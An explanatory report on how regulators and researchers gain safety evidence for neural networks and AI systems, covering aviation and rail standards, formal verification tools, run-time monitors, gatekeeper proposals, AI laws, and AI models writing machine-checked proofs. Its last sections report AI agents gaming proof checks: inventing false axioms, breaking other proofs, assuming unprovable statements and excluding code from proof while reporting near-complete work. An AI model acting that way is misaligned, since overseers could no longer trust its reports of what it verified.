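The industry standard has taken longer than its committee hoped. SAE International and EUROCAE set up the committee in 2019. Its chairman at the time, Mark Roboff, predicted in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that a means of compliance would be ready by autumn 2022. He also noted that EASA, in its road map, expected the first certified AI component by 2025. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's target date for publishing the standard is now 31 December 2026. EUROCAE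 will call it ED-324, and SAE will call it ARP6983.

The draft covers only supervised learning, which trains on examples labeled with correct answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It allows airborne software up to level C. For air traffic control software, it allows the second-strictest level, one step higher than EASA's concept paper. The committee's presentation describes the draft as performance-based and doesn't give proof a specific role.

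| Document | Where a network may be used | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | Basic Integrity without a mark against it; SIL 1 to 4 with recorded reasons | In force since 2023 |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Airborne levels C to E; the two lower levels for air traffic control | Guidance |
| Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 | Airborne levels C to E; all but the strictest level for air traffic control | Draft |

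The FAA has published less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than objectives that an applicant could satisfy one by one. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, treat a network frozen before service differently from one that keeps learning, and rely on industry standards where it can. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

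The line between levels B and C makes some statistical sense. Level C software can contribute to a "major" failure condition at worst, and showing the acceptable rate for that condition with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months on 100 simulators. That is feasible if the simulated flights are realistic, but level A would take billions of hours. Regulators wouldn't make this argument themselves, because they don't treat assurance levels as failure rates, but it shows why they can accept neural networks at level C based on performance data. At levels A and B they would need some other kind of evidence, and proof is an obvious candidate.

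Roboff suggested that authorities could instead examine networks the way an examiner tests a trainee pilot, with a check ride rather than a study of the trainee's neurons. But examiners have long experience of how people who pass a check ride behave in situations it didn't include, and little such experience with networks. A network that recognises a runway in one picture may miss it in another that looks the same to a person.

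### How a tool proves something about a network

The methods are relatives of the ones in earlier sections. A very small invented network shows how they work. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two nodes that each replace a negative value with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. Using abstract interpretation, the tool computes that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. It can't rule out a violation because it doesn't keep track of the fact that the two nodes are never positive together.

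Splitting the problem by the sign of x solves this. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x < 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1. The property therefore holds for every input.

Each node can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The tools are practical because they first calculate the range of values each node can take. For the inputs in question, most nodes can only be positive or only be negative, so the tools split only the few undecided nodes into separate cases. A proof therefore gets harder with more undecided nodes, and their number grows with the range of inputs as well as the size of the network.

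### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for much flight hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in a total of about three megabytes. Each network has about 13,000 weights in six layers of 50 nodes. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

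Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a solver that splits nodes only when it has to.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead and approaching: don't advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours for the 41 |
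| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the least preferred advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 failed | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The last row is the best-known result. After 11 hours, the solver found an input for which the network gave some other advice. An engineer can run the network on that input and see the fault, so a failed proof is more useful here than an alarm that may be false.

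ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case. The networks were small, and their inputs were physical quantities that engineers can use to define safe advice. The table the networks imitate also records the intended behaviour. EASA later chose ACAS Xu as one of three examples in MLEAP, its research project on approving machine learning. The other two, transcribing air traffic control speech and finding damage in photographs, have no such table.

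In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace, the successor of Rockwell Collins, finished ForMuLA, a study of formal methods in learning assurance. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. The engineers used formal and statistical methods to check stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Some of the checks were for monotonicity, for example that signs of more wear never lengthen the predicted life. Cofer (2023), of Collins, presented formal methods as an anticipated means of complying with several of EASA's objectives, and wrote that EASA had validated the proposal. This did not amount to certification credit, because the study covered no product seeking approval. EASA also concluded that the tools would have to handle larger networks.

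Collins has since tried to prove how well a network generalises, which is normally a statistical question. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins describes dividing the range of inputs into regions and proving that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. The method requires a known function to compare the network with, and a small number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into ten intervals gives 100,000 regions for five inputs, which a computer can check, but 10²⁰ for 20 inputs, which is too many.

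Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), who reported on the fourth one, list 186 questions about ACAS Xu, and the leading tools answered nearly all of them with a limit of about two minutes each. In 2017 some of the same questions took hours. One tool, α,β-CROWN, finished first every year from 2021 to 2025. The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

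| Network | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Collins bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Small vision transformers, which classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 150,528 |

The last row shows that the number of weights alone is a poor guide to what tools can prove about a network. Tools can prove properties of VGG-16 when only a few of its 150,528 inputs vary, because most nodes are then fixed in advance. They are far from being able to prove properties that hold for every image a camera might produce. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024, has nearly 5,000 times as many weights as VGG-16.

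For image networks, specifying the property to prove is a bigger problem than the size of the network. The usual property is local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This is useful, but it covers only pictures close to the given one. If the network wrongly classifies the track as clear in that picture, the proof shows that it gives the same wrong answer for all the similar ones. The property that matters is that the network reports every person on the track. Stating it formally would require a definition of "person" in terms of pixels, which would make the network unnecessary.

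A proof about a network also has to hold for the version that runs on the aircraft. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the flight computer rounds, and engineers often compress a network after training. EASA's objective on later changes to the network addresses the same problem as "property preservation" in DO-333.

### Proving the monitor

Engineers can formally verify a simple program that limits what the network can do, instead of verifying the network itself. The program, developed and certified in the ordinary way, checks each command from the network and replaces any that could be dangerous. ASTM International, an American standards body, published a practice for such run-time assurance in aircraft in 2017, and CENELEC recommends a similar arrangement, the "safety bag", at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

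Suppose a network drives a train so as to save energy, and a trackside computer supplies the limit that the train must not pass. Let v be the speed, r the distance left before the limit, T the length of a computing cycle, A the greatest acceleration the motors can produce, and b the deceleration that the emergency brake guarantees. A train at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the monitor has to preserve the invariant:

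v²/(2b) ≤ r

In each cycle, the monitor assumes the worst the network could do, which is to accelerate fully until the next check. It lets the network's command through only if the train could still stop afterwards:

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ r

Otherwise it applies the emergency brake. The proof has two cases.

If the monitor lets the command through, the train covers at most vT + ½AT² during the cycle, and its speed at the end is at most v + AT. The monitor's test ensures that the distance left is then at least (v + AT)²/(2b), which is enough to stop from that speed, so the invariant still holds.

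**The monitor brakes.** If the train doesn't stop within the cycle, its speed falls to v − bT and it covers vT − ½bT². Its stopping distance is then (v − bT)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) − vT + ½bT². This is shorter than before by exactly the distance covered, so it is still no more than the distance left. If the train does stop within the cycle, it has covered v²/(2b), which was no more than r.

With v = 20 metres per second, T = 0.5 seconds, and A and b both 1 metre per second squared, the test requires 10.125 + 210.125 = 220.25 metres. If 215 metres remain, the monitor brakes, and the train stops after 200 metres.

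An engineer could write this monitor in B and prove it with the methods that Matra used on Line 14. The proof doesn't cover the network, so the network can be any size. The developer must also show that the network can't interfere with the monitor, for instance by overwriting its memory or using up its computing time. If the assessor accepts that separation, the monitor performs the safety function, and the supplier can argue that the network needs only Basic Integrity, a level at which EN 50716 doesn't advise against machine learning.

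A monitor that assumes weaker braking will interrupt the network more often, and the line may carry fewer trains as a result. For example, if the brake can guarantee a deceleration of only 0.5 metres per second squared on wet rails, the required distance rises from about 220 to 430 metres.

EASA also lists monitoring a network's output, with a conventional backup to take over, as a way to reduce the remaining risk when an applicant can't fully meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives. It doesn't accept a monitor as a substitute for the safety assessment. The backup also has to be able to do the job, since an aircraft needs a second way to keep flying, whereas a train can usually stop.

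The method works for the energy-saving network because the limit comes from a source other than the network, but it doesn't work for the network that looks for people on the track. Suppose someone is standing 150 metres ahead, the network misses them, and the next known limit is 400 metres away. The monitor calculates with r = 400, finds enough room, and lets the train continue at 20 metres per second. The proof is still correct. To protect that person, the monitor would need an independent way to detect them, such as radar or a fence with sensors, and the supplier would then have to show that this detector works.

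## Proposals and laws on safety evidence for AI

Aviation and railway authorities can refuse a neural network that lacks convincing evidence, but most AI systems reach the public without any authority judging their safety. Some researchers want developers of powerful AI to produce a mathematical guarantee of its safety before deploying it. The laws governments have passed so far mostly require documents and audits.

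### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers should have to show with high confidence that a system is safe if its risk or capability is above some threshold. They don't think testing is enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

Their alternative has three parts, and the train monitor from the previous section happens to have all of them:

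- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the train, it consists of the equations of motion, the greatest acceleration and the guaranteed braking.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Here, the train must never pass its limit.
- A **verifier** produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Here, that is the proof with two cases.

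The guarantee can be something other than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three strong enough. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. At level 8, an automatic search covers more and more of the system's possible behaviour, and the developer can calculate how much remains unexplored. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 adds that a person can read and check the proof. A law based on this scheme would therefore not strictly require a proof, since it would also accept a sound bound on the probability of failure.

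The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a system is proved safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong about reality with probability at most ε at each step, the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Keeping it at 99.9% over a million steps requires an ε of at most about one in a billion. Trying to establish such accuracy by observation alone would raise the problem that Butler and Finelli described for software.

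A cautious model makes this easier, as when the train monitor assumes the worst command. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by allowing a set of possible human behaviours and having a verifier check the specification for each one.

Specifications are harder to write for general systems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

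The examples range from translating C programs into another language to stabilising the climate. The specification for the translation requires both programs to behave the same way, which is close to what Matra and Airbus have already proved about code. For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease, and biologists have no complete description of that.

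### Programs that carry their own proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a proof requirement in the strict sense. Every program on powerful hardware would carry a proof that it meets a specification, and the hardware would not run a program without a valid proof. The idea of attaching such a proof to a program, called proof-carrying code, dates from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

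For example, take a machine that makes DNA to order, with the specification that it must never produce a sequence on a list of dangerous pathogens:

1. The developer writes the control program and finds a proof that it checks every order against the list. An AI system may do both jobs.
2. The developer sends the program and the proof to the machine.
3. A small checker inside the machine goes through the proof step by step.
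4. The machine runs the program only if every step is valid.

Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it takes little computation, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. RATP's solvers similarly write logs for a separate checker. The proof would not stop the machine from making a pathogen that was not on the list.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy the regulator before selling a drug. Enforcement would be automatic, though, because governments would require the makers of powerful hardware to build in a check of the proofs. This would prevent exceptions like the one the British Ministry of Defence made for the C-130J. But the standard would have to be global, as Tegmark and Omohundro say, because a developer could otherwise buy chips without the check.

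They expect that the programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Their evidence is mostly about proving theorems. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in one formal library in 2020, and one from Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. These results support the claim that AI can find proofs, but not that anyone can turn a language model's abilities into readable code.

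### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In 2025 ARIA described the programme's aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. Its guarantees were meant to resemble those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The original programme covered bounded tasks such as running energy networks, planning clinical trials and managing telecommunications.

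Suppose a gatekeeper checks an AI's plan for charging a battery on the electricity grid. The battery holds 50 megawatt-hours and must stay between 10 and 90. The AI proposes adding 20 in each of the next two hours, which would bring it to exactly 90. But according to the world model, the actual charge can differ from the plan by up to 5 each hour, so the battery could reach 50 + 25 + 25 = 100. The gatekeeper would reject the plan, regardless of how capable the AI is. It would accept 15 an hour, because the charge could then reach at most 90.

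ARIA has since changed the programme substantially. The programme's new director, Ammann, gives two reasons in her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from developing specialised machine learning to building tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA's web page for the programme, also called *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

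The programme now has two parts and ends in late 2027:

- **Tooling** pays for an open-source toolkit with which many AI agents can write formal models, specifications and proofs, and people can review them.
- **Applications** concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled the planned second call for projects in areas such as energy and logistics. The projects from the first phase continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in that industry.

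The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call in which teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and a separate team attacks the results. Applications opened on 4 September 2026, and the current batch closes on 31 October. These projects use AI to produce verified software rather than verifying AI systems. ARIA's energy and logistics work was closer to verified AI, but ARIA has no plans to fund it on the original scale.

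The change also affects where demand might come from. ARIA had hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should only be deployed behind a gatekeeper. It still expects its tools to be useful, but it no longer relies on that consensus forming in time.

### A failure rate set by the authority

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage scheme that borrows from aviation but does not require formal proof. First, an authority publishes an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer then shows statistically that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl argue that current laws require "acceptable risk" without giving a number, and that a published number would let anyone repeat the test.

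The tool RoMA starts with one input, such as a picture in which a car's braking system has recognised a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a chosen threshold.

Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. A normally distributed score would exceed that threshold, which is six standard deviations above the average, about once in a billion times. A developer could therefore report a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after testing perhaps 1,000 copies, none of which failed. That figure depends on the scores following a normal distribution far above any score the developer has seen. RoMA tests whether the scores look normal, but 1,000 scores contain almost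 no information about a one-in-a-billion event.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact counts on the small ACAS Xu networks and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate moderate failure rates, but an error of even 0.01% would be far too large to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹.

To cover more than one picture, a second tool averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. For 99% confidence and a margin of t, this requires ln(100)/(2t²) pictures. A margin of one in a thousand needs 2.3 million, which is practical. Levy and Perl's example uses the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹, and a margin that small needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million per second. They say the developer can calculate the sample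 size in advance but don't give it for this example.

The tool also uses only pictures that the network already classified correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian whom the network always misses. The aviation precedent is weaker than they suggest, because authorities don't measure flight-control software against 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA is an academic method without the decades of use behind aviation's methods, that the normal distribution sometimes doesn't fit, and that the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one. The scheme looks most useful for modest thresholds, where an authority can repeat the test itself without access to the network's weights.

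### What the laws require

Few AI laws control entry to the market as an aircraft's type certificate does.

| Law or agreement | What it requires | Condition for release? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Yes, but developers largely assess themselves | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework, reports on new models, a yearly independent audit | No approval, but the report is due by release | Starts January 2027, most duties January 2028 |
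| California SB 53 | A safety framework and incident reports | No | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's SB 53 | No | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and registration for AI auditors | No | Signed September 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | No, it is voluntary | Signed September 2026 |

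**The EU AI Act** comes closest to requiring a type certificate. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one used in recruitment or policing, a developer must complete a conformity assessment. The developer must also provide for human oversight and keep extensive technical documentation. According to Levy and Perl, the Act requires evidence about risk management, accuracy and robustness without saying what form it must take. They cite the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that developers largely certify themselves. In most cases, then, no authority has to accept the assessment before the system is sold.

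The EU AI Act leaves the details of its high-risk requirements to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. EU law presumes that a product built to such a standard meets the matching legal requirements. These standards could therefore list formal proof in an approved combination of techniques, as the railway software standard does. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

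**Illinois SB 315** applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, these larger companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report on each new model before or when they deploy it, and pay for an independent audit every year.

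The audit tests whether the developer has followed its own framework. If the framework promises 200 test questions about biological weapons before each release, the auditor can check that the developer asked them, but the law gives no standard for whether 200 is enough. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The objection has some force, since aviation certifiers can compare the evidence with the objectives in DO-178C, and the law gives AI auditors no equivalent.

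Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as moving from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. That is a real change, but the evidence is still about the company's processes rather than a stated property of the model. The penalties are also small for companies large enough to need an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins.

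**California** regulates AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires them to register from 2029, while SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for auditors. Neither law makes an audit a condition of doing business, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives developers a reason to get one. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing auditors inside AI companies.

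**New York's RAISE Act** follows the same template as the California and Illinois laws on frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Sources disagree about whether it requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins write that New York has nothing comparable to the Illinois audit. They are probably right, since Davis Wright Tremaine also list the audit among the features that Illinois added. WTOP News may have described the act as it stood before New York amended it.

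**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. It is voluntary, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the laws California was passing in the same weeks.

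The published summaries of the state laws describe frameworks, reports and audits, and none mentions formal verification. The statutes themselves may mention it, but lawyers advising AI companies would probably have reported a clause that let a proof replace an audit. An Illinois developer could promise proofs in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that it had produced them, but a developer that promised only tests would also comply.

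## Whether a proof requirement could make verified AI competitive

The cases so far differ in who wanted proof, how hard they could insist on it, and what the developer got in return.

| | Line 14 | Paris after the tender clause | Airbus | British defence equipment | Railway standard on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted proof | RATP, as customer | RATP, as customer | Airbus, as developer | Ministry of Defence, as customer | CENELEC's committee |
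| Force | Contract | Encouragement | Company policy | Compulsory from 1991 to 2005 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Alternatives | None | Whatever the assessor and the state accepted | Unit tests for code that developers couldn't prove | None on paper, exceptions in practice | Static analysis |
| What proof replaced | Unit and integration tests | Some validation tests | Unit tests | No unit tests on SHOLIS | Static analysis |
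| Specification | No software change reported from 1998 to 2016 | Long-established signalling principles | New for each product, then maintained for decades | New for each purchase | New for each system |
| Buyers | One | One | In-house | One | Many operators |
| Outcome | In service since 1998 | Proof continued, partly at RATP's expense | 98.5% of C functions proved on three products | Ministry switched to safety cases | No public sign of wide use |

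No certification authority required proof in any of these cases. RATP and the ministry demanded it as customers, and Airbus chose it. The authorities did influence Airbus's choice, though. They required it to check every function against its requirement, which was expensive to do by testing, and they accepted proofs in place of tests.

RATP and the ministry are the most comparable cases, since each was a single large buyer that required proof from its suppliers. RATP's supplier dropped tests in exchange for doing the proofs and kept using B afterwards. Praxis kept its unit tests on SHOLIS, and the ministry later gave up the requirement, most likely because it wanted to buy finished products that nobody had proved. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more. Both differences are bad signs for a proof requirement in AI, because developers mostly sell AI as a finished product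 to many buyers and have few tests that a proof could replace.

### Shutting out the cheaper product

Verified AI is competitive if buyers choose it over unverified AI at the price its developer has to charge. The unverified product will usually be cheaper, but a rule requiring proof can remove it from the market. Airbus's flight-control software doesn't compete with software from a firm that skipped verification, because no authority would let an aircraft with unverified flight-control software carry passengers.

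Suppose a freight yard can run its operations in four ways, with these invented yearly costs:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Unverified AI | 10 |
| AI certified on tests and reviews | 30 |
| Verified AI | 40 |
| Staff without AI | 60 |

With no rule, the yard pays 10 for unverified AI. If the rule demands certification but accepts tests, the yard pays 30 for AI certified by testing, which is still cheaper than verified AI. Under a proof requirement, the yard's only alternative to verified AI is its staff, who cost 20 more, so it buys verified AI. But if the staff cost 35, the yard would keep them instead of buying verified AI.

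Aviation and railway rules demand certification but accept tests as evidence, so they have created a market for certified software and a much smaller one for proved software. The value of automating also limits how much evidence a rule can demand before buyers give up on it. RATP could tolerate a demanding rule because SACEM's shorter interval between trains saved it from building another line. An office that would save only a few hours a week with an AI system would tolerate much less.

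### Making the tests expensive

Rules can also favour proof without requiring it, by making the alternative evidence expensive. These numbers are again illustrative:

| Market | Required unit testing | Proof | Effect of choosing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as flight controls | 30 | 7.5 | Saves 22.5 |
| Ordinary commercial software | 5 | 7.5 | Loses 2.5 |

The proof is the same in both markets. It pays in the first because the developer would otherwise have to spend 30 on tests.

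The saving also depends on certification credit. Let T be the cost of the required tests, c the share of them that the authority lets the developer drop, and P the cost of the proof. Proof pays if:

c × T > P

In the strict market, proof saves money only if the authority lets the developer drop more than 25% of the tests (c > 25%). If the developer can drop a third of them, proof saves 10 and costs 7.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If the developer can drop none, as happened on SACEM, proof adds 7.5 to the total cost. In the ordinary market, proof loses money even if it replaces every test.

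A developer also has to train its engineers and qualify its tools. If this is a one-time cost of 60, the company needs three products in the strict market to recover it, since two save only 45. This favours a company like Airbus over one with a single small program.

Both T and c are low for most AI products. Current AI laws mostly require documents and audits, which cost little compared with testing every function of a flight computer. Developers test general assistants for problems such as harmful answers, and a proof that an assistant's payment software respects a spending limit replaces none of those tests.

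An authority could raise T by, for example, requiring the maker of a delivery robot to show, with 95% confidence, less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The maker would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and perhaps the same again after every major software change. It would pay well for a proof that let it skip most of those hours. But aviation's testing rules were not written to create demand for proofs, and a robot testing rule would also have to be worth having for its own sake, because it would raise costs for every robot maker, including those with nothing they could prove.

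### Proofs written by AI models

The cost of proof, P, has been falling because AI models have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs about software. A proof checker automatically accepts or rejects each attempt, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this feedback as an ideal reward signal for training.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports results for several models on small, separate tasks. The best model verified 89.2% of 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On 4,006 tasks in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant, the best result was 38.0%.

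Real systems are much harder to verify. The original proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, took about 20 person-years. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

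Later in 2026, several teams reported proofs of whole programs. They used agents, which are AI models that search through files, run the proof checker and revise their own work.

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, applied this to Curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, a set of trusted mathematical facts, and the order of work. The agent wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $467. The original developers had reported a five-month effort by three people. Sun and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11.4 hours exclude the human preparation. On a much smaller encryption library, once people had written a formal version of the public standard,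 the agent finished in 15 minutes for about $4.

The second example uses SPARK, the language used for SHOLIS and the C-130J. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, including encryption and network protocols, and the tools discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent on one encryption scheme, while comparable work had taken a junior developer about six weeks. He estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less time, but calls this single comparison illustrative. Most of the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, but for a few components, such as the hash functions, they show that the code computes the right result.

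The largest of these projects concerns xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved properties of the compiled program on a detailed model of the processor, so they didn't have to trust the compiler. The work took them 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rental of several large virtual machines. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

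The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years probably overstates the change. Both authors are experts in verifying operating systems, and they typed over 6,000 prompts, totaling 160,000 words. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at inventing the abstractions that make a large proof manageable. For example, the agents described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks until the authors made them introduce files and directories. The theorems also cover only what the system must never do, so a version of xv6 that printed nothing would satisfy them.

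According to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct. The researchers guided it but wrote none of the proof themselves, though they had an earlier proof of a similar stage as a pattern. In *Specula* (2026), agents used model checking instead of proof. They built and checked models of 48 systems, at a median cost of $57 and a median time of 3.7 hours per system.

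Nearly all of this evidence comes from teams reporting on their own methods, often on programs that suited those methods. Sun and colleagues say they chose favourable libraries. But the results agree with one another and others can rerun many of the proofs, so it seems safe to conclude that the labour of proving ordinary code has fallen a great deal.

### What cheaper proof changes

In the ordinary market above, proof cost 7.5 and testing cost 5. Suppose 3 of the 7.5 goes on writing and agreeing the specification, and 4.5 on the proof itself. If AI cuts the 4.5 to 0.5, the total falls to 3.5, and proof becomes 1.5 cheaper than testing even without a rule requiring it. But AI models also write tests, and if that cuts the cost of testing from 5 to 2, proof is again more expensive, by 1.5.

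Tests may provide less assurance than proofs, however. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Its fixes passed the projects' hidden tests 85.0% of the time. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the accepted one, and only 58.2% survived. Buyers who care about this gap have a reason to pay for stronger evidence than passing tests.

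The same experiment shows that the remaining difficulty is writing the specification. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the model fixed about 95% of the bugs. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered too little. For example, if a program both saves and reloads dates wrongly, a specification that covers only saving allows a valid proof even if reloading is still broken. The auditors were also AI models, so the 56% is an estimate.

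Philipp had the same problem in his network software. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for a session key, and every proof succeeded because no specification mentioned their order. The error was discovered only when the program tried to communicate with an independent implementation and the first encrypted message failed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) likewise concludes that people should now focus on specifications.

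Agents also find ways around proof requirements. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported 97.1% of the Curve25519-dalek proofs complete. An audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the agent had made up, 10 of which were false, and that five others had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The prompt had forbidden both practices, so the researchers replaced the instructions with automatic checks that reject any new axiom or any damage to another module. Philipp's agent told the prover to assume statements it could not prove, and after he banned that, it excluded code from proof in many places.

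A certification authority can't treat a passing proof as sufficient evidence. It has to know which axioms the proof uses, what the developer left out, and whether the theorem establishes anything useful. Some of this is easy to check. Anyone with a 24-core machine can rerun the xv6 proofs and list every axiom in about 81 minutes. Reading the theorem takes longer, because the statement about what a user sees on the screen depends on 4,627 lines of definitions as well as the processor model. At one point in that project, the theorem about surviving a crash was worthless because it assumed a fresh disk after every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the authors found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

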